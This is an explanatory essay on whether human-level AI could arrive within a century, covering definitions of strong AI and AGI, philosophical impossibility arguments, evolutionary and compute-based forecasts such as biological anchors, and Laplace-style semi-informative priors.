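# Whether human-level AI could arrive within a century, and whether the public would notice in time

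## What strong AI means and what is claimed about it

Strong AI is a machine that can do all kinds of intellectual work about as well as people can, rather than only one speciality such as chess or translation. Most researchers now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer, and some people now believe such a machine already exists. Much of the debate is about when it could arrive, what sort of research could produce it, and whether society would be ready.

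Predicting human-level AI within a century was once bold but now looks cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasts written for RAND, an American research organisation, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. But these dates mean little unless it is clear what the forecasters expect to arrive.

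### Two senses of "strong AI"

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" differently, for the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind", meaning that it literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He argued against this view but did not object to "weak AI", his name for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind.

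Searle's example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, a detail missing from the story. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing he lacks. Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper. Searle answered that the man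 could memorise all of it and work outdoors, and he still would not understand Chinese.

Whoever is right, the dispute does not affect the forecasters' question, because Searle grants from the start that the answers are as good as a person's. Forecasters would count a machine as strong AI if it could draft the contract or find the fault in the accounts, even if it had no mind. A machine with a dim mind that could do neither would not qualify. Tomasik uses "strong AI" in the forecasters' sense in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, and the three claims below use it the same way.

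People still confuse the two senses. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked ten technologists and thinkers about computers as capable as the brain. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rewrote the question to be about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and said they were well over 100 years off. He was answering a harder question than the others were, so his estimate should not be grouped with theirs.

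The way people build these systems has also changed. Schank's group had to give its program knowledge of what happens in restaurants. Developers now rely mostly on *training*, an automatic process that adjusts a very large set of numbers inside a system, a little at a time, until its output fits a set of examples or earns a high score. A *language model* is a system trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. *Compute* is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system, usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The RAND review is an example of what language models could do in late 2025. They wrote most of its prose, and the human researchers corrected invented citations, outdated facts and repetitions.

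### Four definitions and one imagined machine

Suppose a company builds a system that matches a competent employee at all the office work people do at a computer, from correspondence and bookkeeping to programming. It cannot repair a boiler, and running it costs more than the employee's salary.

The system is strong AI by the definition at the start of this section, because it does intellectual work to a human standard and the definition sets no condition about price. It cannot do the manual part of repairing a boiler, but the part that takes thought is the diagnosis, which it could presumably make from a description and some photographs.

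The term *artificial general intelligence* is harder to apply because people define it in several ways. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues use nearly the same wording but concede that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. Whether the office system qualifies therefore depends on how work is measured, not on the system's price. It might qualify if work is measured by wages in a rich country, but probably not if it is measured by hours worked across the world, which include all the farming, building, cooking and nursing.

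Other definitions of AGI leave out the economy. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed one that compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. Using adapted psychological tests, they scored two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. Developers have since released stronger models. A test of this kind is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme that lets people compare systems. The office system would probably score well, but its job description is not enough to determine its score. Some forecasters use a more demanding definition, which requires a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office system does not meet this definition because it is only competent.

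*High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, is a term from surveys of AI researchers. In the stricter wording, unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The office system fails this test because it can't repair the boiler and because it costs more than human workers. An older wording, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, requires only that machines can carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. Under this wording, price doesn't matter and heating engineering is just one profession among many, so whether the system qualifies depends on how many professions consist of desk work. The same machine can therefore fail HLMI in one survey and arguably meet it in another. The wordings are easy to mix up. Sarma and colleagues, for example, use the stricter idea in their summary and the looser one in a later chapter.

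*Full automation of labour* is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation. The office system does not meet this definition either, because it cannot do the heating engineer's job. Full automation of labour seems close to strict HLMI, since occupations are made of tasks, but the median forecasts for the two in a 2023 survey were 69 years apart.

*Transformative AI* is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters have since tried to make this measurable, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Nobody could tell from the office system's abilities whether it qualifies. While it costs more than an employee, most firms would not use it and little would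 change. If its price fell by 90%, it might transform the economy with no new abilities, even though the boilers would still need a human.

The price matters for only some of these definitions because they mark different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; people use it widely; and it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. Decades can pass between stages, as when American factories took up electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. The gap between release and wide use can be much shorter. ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot, had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The claim that strong AI could arrive within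 a century is about the first stage, which most people don't see, but how well society prepares depends on all three.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Three claims often travel together:

1. Timing: strong AI could plausibly arrive within a century.
2. Route: gradual research, without a common plan for building it, could produce it.
3. Readiness: society may notice its approach, or prepare for it, too late.

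The timing claim could be wrong even if the other two are right. The economist Robin Hanson told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that computers as capable as the brain were two to four centuries away unless somebody managed to emulate a brain by copying its workings into software. If he is right and nobody does, researchers could still reach human-level AI through many small improvements, and people in the 2300s could be as badly prepared for it as people are today.

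Strong AI could also arrive by a different route. Tomasik mentions that governments might take control of the research and keep its advances secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. If gradual, uncoordinated work were bound to stall and only such a project could produce strong AI, the claim about the route would be false. Strong AI might still arrive within fifty years, but the public would very likely hear of it late.

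Tomasik himself is an example of the remaining case. He expected AI to transform the world later this century, and he thought broad AI could come from combining a great deal of narrow work in the right ways. But in May 2014 he wrote that he found it hard to imagine mainstream society ignoring the subject forever, and he expected others to "pick up the slack" as it became more prominent. So he accepted the claims about timing and route but largely rejected the one about readiness. Nine months later he added that the wave of publicity after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come far sooner than he had imagined.

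That note is evidence about whether society would notice strong AI in time, which is only half of the readiness claim. Society could notice in time and still be unprepared. Tomasik allowed that AI might turn out like nuclear weapons, which everyone fears but countries in an arms race cannot stop.

The claims are separate, so evidence for one does not automatically support all three. If each had a probability of 70% and they were independent, the probability that all three were true would be only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). They are surely not independent, since an early arrival leaves less time to prepare, so the figure only illustrates that three claims can each be likely without being likely to all be true. Because the readiness claim is worded with "may", its defenders need to show a serious risk of being late, not that lateness is certain.

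### Which century, and how plausible

In the 1952 BBC radio discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, the British mathematician Alan Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in his imitation game with "no questions barred", a phrase used by his fellow participant, the mathematician Max Newman. In the game, a person questions a hidden player by typed messages, and a machine tries to pass for human. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who worked from the BBC's scripts, quotes Turing's remark in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the same figure in its entry on the Turing test.

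Turing is better known for forecasting a much earlier date. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) reprints the forecast from his 1950 paper that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. The two forecasts are compatible, because fooling three people in ten for five minutes is far easier than withstanding any question anyone might ask. Turing was also unsure that a machine would ever succeed. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computing pioneer Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves also prints, he allowed that the machine might need more storage than people would ever have, or that nobody would find the right program.

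Whether Turing's 1952 remark counts for or against strong AI "within a century" depends on what the phrase means. If it means within a hundred years of the speaker's date, Turing denied it, since his earliest date was 2052. If it means within the present century, with a deadline of 2100, his remark leaves 48 years in which the machine could arrive on time. (Passing the test is not quite the same as doing all intellectual work, but the problem with the dates would be the same.) Both usages are common. In the 2017 IEEE Spectrum answers, Hanson wrote "within a century or so" for the case in which brain emulation succeeds, which points to about 2117, while the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt wrote "in the 21st century".

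In October 2026, "within a century" can mean within a hundred years, by 2126, or before the calendar century ends, by 2100. The 2100 deadline is better to argue about because it is fixed, while the hundred-year deadline moves later each time someone renews the claim. It is also stricter, so evidence that strong AI is plausible by 2100 covers 2126 as well.

"Plausible" needs a number too. It has to mean more than "not impossible", which would make the claim too weak to matter, and less than "more likely than not", which would be a different claim. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a conflict over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, events that governments must plan for even if they consider them unlikely, but they give no figure. One in ten is a reasonable minimum because it leaves room for real doubt, yet a government that ignored a danger with that probability would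 look negligent. This threshold is a convention, and a reader who prefers one in five can use that instead.

Forecasts seldom come in this form, so they have to be converted. Tomasik put the chance of at least human-level AI at about 75% within roughly 300 years, provided no major disaster intervened. If the chance were the same in every century, the probability of getting through one century without it would be the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63. The chance of its arrival in any given century would then be about 37%, well above the floor. The calculation assumes an even spread, but Tomasik's own expectation of a transformation this century suggests that he would have given the earlier years more of the probability.

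The most common type of forecast is the *median forecast*, the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. For a group, it is usually the middle member's year. A median before 2100 implies at least a 50% chance by 2100, five times the 10% that "plausible" requires. A median after 2100 can still be consistent with the claim, because a forecaster who names 2150 may give a 20% or 30% chance of arrival before 2100. To reject the timing claim, a sceptic has to be at least 90% confident that strong AI will not arrive by 2100.

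## The argument from brains, evolution and computing power

Human-level intelligence already exists in people, and a sceptic who is 90% confident that strong AI will not arrive by 2100 has to account for that. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, and natural selection produced it without planning. Perhaps people could make something as capable by copying the brain or by doing deliberately what evolution did. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out both arguments premise by premise, which makes it easier to see what a critic has to deny.

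### Copying the brain or repeating evolution

Chalmers's emulation argument concerns a working copy of the brain in software, one that simulates the brain's internal processes closely enough to behave in roughly the same way:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. An emulated brain would be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something prevents it.

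Chalmers argues from biology that the brain is a machine. Every other organ appears to be a system of parts that obey physical laws, and the brain seems to be no exception. He expects emulation to become possible because computers can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and because knowledge of biological machinery keeps growing. An emulated brain would be human-level AI almost by definition, since he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Searle's Chinese room is therefore not an objection here, because Searle questioned what a program understands, not what it can do.

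The evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without a miracle.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something prevents it.

Evolution had no foresight and no intelligence to work with. Engineers have both, so they ought to be faster.

The phrase "unless something prevents it" covers disasters such as nuclear war, as well as a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop. Chalmers keeps the list narrow because if it included anything that might stop AI from arriving, the conclusion would be true whether or not AI arrived.

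Chalmers defined "before long" as "within centuries", which he called conservative compared with enthusiasts' forecasts. (The statistician I. J. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.) Prinz (2013), in a commentary, took this time frame to mean that superintelligence would not arrive within the lifetime of anyone then alive. So even if both arguments are sound, they do not establish that human-level AI will arrive within a century. Separately, Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades, by about 2040.

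### Whether a computer could do what a brain does

The most radical objection is that no computer could match the mind, however fast it ran. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued this in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the case. They started from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement that those rules cannot prove. A mathematician can still see from outside the rules that the statement is true. Lucas and Penrose reasoned that if her mind were a computer, it would amount to such a set of rules, and there would be a true statement she could never see to be true. A common reply is that she can see the statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about the rules of their own mind.

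Chalmers also answers that strong AI could be possible even if Penrose is right. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that exploits quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce, and people might one day build a device that exploits them too. That device would not be an ordinary computer, so faster computers would not bring it closer, and the hardware estimates later in this section would be irrelevant. A critic who wants to rule out every artificial mind has to deny that the brain is mechanical at all. Chalmers thinks the evidence is against that, though he does not regard the question as settled.

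Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the mind is part of nature but argue that no one could model it. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that no mathematical model can capture human dialogue. They reasoned that since a program can only implement a model, no program can hold a human dialogue, and that without this ability there is no AGI. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extends the argument from dialogue to all of human intelligence, and the second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps its core unchanged. In a review of the book, Simon (2023) called the claim about modelling the "linchpin".

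That claim rests on a technical sense of "complex system". Rapaport (2023) describes two properties of such systems in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. They are *non-ergodic*, meaning that averages over time and space lose information about them, and *non-Markovian*, meaning that what they do next depends on more than their last step or two. In a married couple's conversation, for example, what one of them means by "fine" may depend on a quarrel ten years ago, which no collection of other people's conversations contains. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a machine would have no stable source of examples to learn from.

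Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, replies that they have shown a practical difficulty with current mathematics. To prove impossibility, they would also have to show that no other kind of model could exist, and they have not. He also thinks they ask for too much, for instance by wanting self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, when human drivers are not. Because people differ widely in intelligence, a machine only has to fall somewhere within their range, not match any particular brain.

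A simulated atmosphere drifts away from the real one within a couple of weeks, so it cannot be used to predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a given day next spring, but the spring weather it produces is still realistic. Similarly, an emulated brain might soon behave differently from the brain it copied, but just as intelligently. Unpredictability prevents an exact forecast of one person's behaviour, but strong AI does not require such a forecast.

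*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) allows that science can model complex systems partially, approximately and for limited purposes, so the disagreement is about how good an approximation has to be. The record since 2019 favours Rapaport, because language models now hold long and useful conversations on subjects their developers never planned for. A defender of the paper can reply that the models only imitate conversation and break down in really new situations. That may be right, but it is a claim about how systems perform, which people can test.

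### The proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go further and claim to have formally proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is *intractable* when the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. If the proof holds, developers cannot reach strong AI by training language models on examples of what people do.

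The proof imagines a learner who receives pairs, each made up of a situation and what a human did in it, and who has to find a reasonably short program that behaves in a human-like way. The bar is very low. For a situation *s*, let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set that would count as human-like. The program A has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where *n* is the size of the situation and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but not too quickly. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies to a remark would pass as human, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better than 1%. The learner does not even have to succeed every time. If that much is out of reach, real human-level performance surely is too.

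Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to a problem that computer scientists already regard as intractable. Someone supplies data labelled 0 or 1 and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to determine which is true. They argue that a machine that could learn human-like behaviour could also solve this problem, because one could feed it the labelled data and check whether it found a program that beat chance. They conclude that no such learning machine can exist, since nobody can solve the problem efficiently.

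Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this step. The learner was supposed to cope with data about human behaviour, but the labelled data in the hard problem can follow any pattern that an efficient process can generate. Some of those patterns are as hard to learn as a good cipher is to break. A machine might fail on them and still learn human behaviour very well, so its failure doesn't prove that human behaviour is too hard to learn.

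He adds a test that needs no mathematics. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" throughout leaves every step of the proof intact. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to label ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, although machines have been doing so since 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

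The proof does show that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. But human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People follow the rules when they play chess, and they mostly write grammatical sentences. A learning method suited to this structure may succeed where a general search would not. Guerzhoy discusses possible ways to repair the proof, such as arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes some unlearnable patterns. But people do long calculations with pen and paper, and learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps.

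Guerzhoy acknowledges that none of this proves human-like behaviour *is* learnable. The theorem doesn't settle the question. Even a repaired version would apply only to learning from human data, so it wouldn't rule out emulating a brain.

### What evolution's success is worth as evidence

The evolutionary argument relies on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. This evidence is subject to an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two possible universes. In one, evolution produces human-level intelligence on most planets that have life. In the other, it does so on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either universe, everyone who wonders about the question comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. On the face of it, people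 therefore cannot infer from evolution's success on Earth which universe they are in.

How much the effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of whatever group exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin fell heads, but only 1% of people are if it fell tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence that there are many people. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see the room number. The room number then favors heads by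 the same factor, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument. A universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers, so on this assumption anyone's existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Hardly any discovery in biology could outweigh that evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will find this hard to accept. On the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved does not help the argument, so any support has to come from details that the selection effect does not guarantee.

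Evolution has produced clever animals more than once outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows also became clever independently, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Human observers would have existed whether or not octopuses and crows were clever, so these cases are evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to this level of intelligence is not extremely difficult. They are weaker evidence about the other steps. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and that first nervous system may have been the unlikely step. No other surviving species has reached human-level intelligence.

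The date when humans appeared is further evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose evolution had to pass *n* very unlikely ("hard") steps in order, within the period when Earth can support life. Among planets where evolution completes all the steps, the share that have done so by a given time is the fraction of the period elapsed, raised to the power *n*. Humans appeared with very roughly a fifth of the period left. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished so early. With 50, only about one in 70,000 would. Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence against scenarios with many hard steps, and calculate that at most one is likely to fall in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. But a few hard steps would fit the dates well, and even one could make intelligence very rare.

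The selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not refute it. The evidence is strongest for the period after nervous systems appeared. That period probably also matters most to engineers, since they already have electricity and don't need to recreate cells. But the evidence does not show that engineers will find their own route soon. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, confidence that human ingenuity can match evolution needs other grounds.

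### Where the century comes from

Many forecasters based their dates for human-level AI on computer hardware. They reasoned that if they could work out how much computing a brain does, they could extend the trend in computer speeds to estimate when computers would match it.

Moravec made such an estimate in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robotics researchers knew how much computation a similar job required. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10^9 instructions a second in total. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s.

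In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom based his estimate on neurons instead. He assumed 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 connections carrying 100 signals a second, and five bits of information per signal. This comes to about 10^17 operations a second. Taking Moravec's figure as the lower limit, he expected the fastest computers to pass through this range between 2004 and 2024, and he argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. In a later review for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, with a plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17.

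The hardware arrived roughly when expected. Shulman and Bostrom gave the speed of the Japanese K computer, then the world's fastest, as 10^16 operations a second, and in 2022 the American machine Frontier passed 10^18. Speed alone did not make either machine intelligent, because nobody had the software. Chalmers had warned in 2010 that software was the main bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

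Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to address this in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Developers now obtain the software through training, so she estimated the compute needed to train a transformative system, not just to run one. She assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and allowed a machine about ten times as many. She then looked to biology for clues, which she called anchors, to how much training the machine would need.

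The anchors range from the computation that one brain does while growing up to the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She put most of her weight on estimates in between, which assume that a brain-sized network would need about as much data for its size as existing networks do. These estimates run from roughly 10^30 to 10^37 FLOP, depending on how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, whereas someone learning to run a company may wait years. Another anchor, at about 10^33 FLOP, uses the size of the human genome as a guide to how complicated the finished system has to be.

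Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount of compute, assuming that every year chips get cheaper, budgets grow and training methods need less compute. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050 and nearly 80% by 2100. A century seemed a reasonable timeframe under this method because affordable compute would pass most of the anchors by then.

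Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that what a brain uses is no guide to what a computer needs. This is a serious objection, and measuring the brain more carefully can't answer it. But anchors can still be useful as markers on a very long scale, and developers had passed one of them by 2026.

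### Five hundred lifetimes of computing

Take a brain at 10^15 operations a second and a life so far of 10^9 seconds, which is about 32 years:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That equals about 20 lifetimes of brain computation. The largest published estimate is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Even if Carlsmith's highest figure for the brain is right, and a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, training Grok 4 took about five times that much.

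Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any one time across all animals, including insects. On their crudest model, simulating a neuron takes about one operation a second. Simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, would therefore take about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. More detailed neuron models would raise this by up to ten orders of magnitude. Cotra's evolution anchor is about 10^41 FLOP, close to the bottom of this range.

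The distance from Grok 4 to Cotra's figure is a factor of 10^41 ÷ (5 × 10^26), or 2 × 10^14. The compute behind the largest training runs has been growing by four to five times a year. At five times a year, the gap would close in

log(2 × 10^14) ÷ log 5 ≈ 20.5 years

which would be around the end of 2045. That sounds surprisingly near, but growth can't continue at this rate for anything like so long. Suppose a run of Grok 4's size costs half a billion dollars. At the same prices, a run of 10^41 FLOP would cost about 10^23 dollars, or nearly a billion times what the world economy produces in a year. Shulman and Bostrom took computers to become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. If prices fell at that pace for two decades, the bill would still be close to a million times the world's annual output. Electricity is just as limiting. At 10^12 operations per joule, which is roughly what current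 AI chips achieve, the run would need about a billion years of the world's present supply.

So the growth has to slow down long before 2045. If chips improve at the pace just given, spending on the largest run has to grow about 3.5-fold a year for compute to grow fivefold. Starting from half a billion dollars, spending would reach a trillion, nearly 1% of world output, in about six years. The largest run would then use about 8 × 10^30 FLOP in 2031, roughly where Cotra's middle anchors begin. If spending then levelled off and only the chips kept improving, compute would take almost 70 years to grow the remaining ten orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor. That moves the date for reaching it from 2045 to the very end of the century, even on the generous assumption that chips keep improving until then.

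The anchor is probably an overestimate of what engineers need, though. Much of natural selection went into things like immune systems, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and they found no good way to narrow this down. That range is too wide to predict a date. A reduction of 10 orders of magnitude would leave a requirement of 10^31 FLOP, which the trend above reaches in the early 2030s, while a reduction of 25 would leave 10^16, which a laptop could have handled years ago.

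### After the lowest threshold

Developers have trained models with hundreds of times more computation than the lifetime anchor, yet people still do not agree that anyone has built a human-level machine. The simplest explanation is that the anchor leaves out evolution, which shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. Present training methods may also be much less efficient than a child's learning. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model, which are far more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

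Passing the threshold weakens one kind of scepticism. In 1998 it was reasonable to say that computers were not powerful enough for anyone to know whether machine intelligence would work. Someone who doubts it now has to blame the method, the data or the kind of machine, and those obstacles could be overcome suddenly or not at all. Passing the threshold also weakens one kind of optimism. Anyone who expected human-level AI to follow automatically once the hardware was fast enough has been wrong for years, unless they think it has already arrived. Testing what today's systems can do is a better way to judge how close they are than counting operations.

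The calculation also helps to explain why so many forecasts now give dates within years or decades. About 14 orders of magnitude separate Grok 4 from Cotra's evolution anchor. If the fast growth lasts until 2031, developers will cross four of them in six years, and then perhaps one every seven years. Someone who has no idea where in that range the real requirement lies, and so treats each order of magnitude as equally likely, should give about a 30% chance that developers reach it by 2031 and spread most of the rest thinly over the decades to 2100. The even spread is only an illustration, and enough compute does not guarantee a working system. But if compute matters most, human-level AI is far more likely to arrive in the next few years than in any similar period later in the century.

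## How likely it is within a century if the route is unknown

Those dates assume that compute matters most. Someone who doubts this, and has no other theory of what strong AI requires, can still make a rough estimate from how long researchers have tried to build it without success. They have been trying since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. This leaves aside the view that strong AI already exists.

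### Seventy years without success

We can't estimate the chance of human-level AI next year just by counting past successes. AI researchers have had none in 70 years, which would make the chance zero, but the same reasoning in 1902 would have ruled out the aeroplane. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the *rule of succession* to answer a similar question, which was how confident people could be that the sun would rise tomorrow if they knew only that it had risen every day so far.

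Let *p* be the chance that one year of research produces strong AI. Suppose that *p* is the same every year and that, before any evidence comes in, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This starting belief is a *uniform prior*. For a given *p*, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Averaging over all the possible values of *p* gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance of N + m failures in a row is 1/(N + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(N + 1) gives the chance of *m* more failures once N have already happened, which is (N + 1)/(N + m + 1). The chance of success at some point in those *m* years is whatever remains:

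m/(N + m + 1)

With 70 failures so far and 100 years to go, this is 100/171, or about 58%.

A uniform prior is too optimistic, as Davidson (2021) explained in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. It implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Anyone who knew a little about research would have expected such an ambitious project to take longer. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, because counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

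Davidson kept Laplace's method but started from a lower chance. A uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary years before the research began, one successful and one not. Davidson's central case is equivalent to adding one success and 299 failures, so the chance in the first year is 1 in 300. After 70 real failures there is one success in 370 years, and the chance for next year is 1 in 370. The chance of failing every year for a century is

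369/370 × 370/371 × … × 468/469 = 369/469

which leaves 100/469, or about 21%, for success. The same calculation with other starting points gives these results, counting from the end of 2026:

| Chance in the first year | By 2036 | By 2100 | By 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 51% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 30% | 37% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 17% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% | 2% | 3% |

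Davidson calls an estimate of this kind a *semi-informative prior*. It uses some background knowledge about how research tends to go, but nothing about how AI works or how close it is. He was forecasting the arrival of a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The cost condition makes this harder to achieve than strong AI.

### Where the first year's chance comes from

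To choose the starting point, Davidson compared AGI with groups of similar things, which forecasters call *reference classes*. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failed projects, so he cautiously gave AI research a 25% chance of succeeding in its first hundred years, which corresponds to a 1 in 300 chance in the first year.

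He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society. He assumed this has happened twice in history and is more likely when technology is advancing quickly, and so put the upper limit at 1 in 130. Mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance each year of settling a well-known open conjecture, but he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. Overall he favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

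The obvious objection is that the choice of comparison decides the answer. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, acknowledges that this choice makes a very big difference. In the table, the chance for the next century rises from 9% at one end of Davidson's preferred range to 37% at the other. A commenter on Davidson's web forum summary, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, added that the same prior ought to apply to mind reading, or to medicine that lengthens lives faster than people age, and that if every such project had a good chance, many extraordinary breakthroughs would soon follow.

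Davidson used a version of this worry to limit his own estimate. He supposed that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that fewer than one would succeed every twenty years, which implies that the first-year chance should be below about 1 in 100. He also denied that his method would make the philosopher's stone look likely. No serious field is looking for it, earlier generations searched for a very long time, and nothing shows that it can exist, whereas humans show that general intelligence can.

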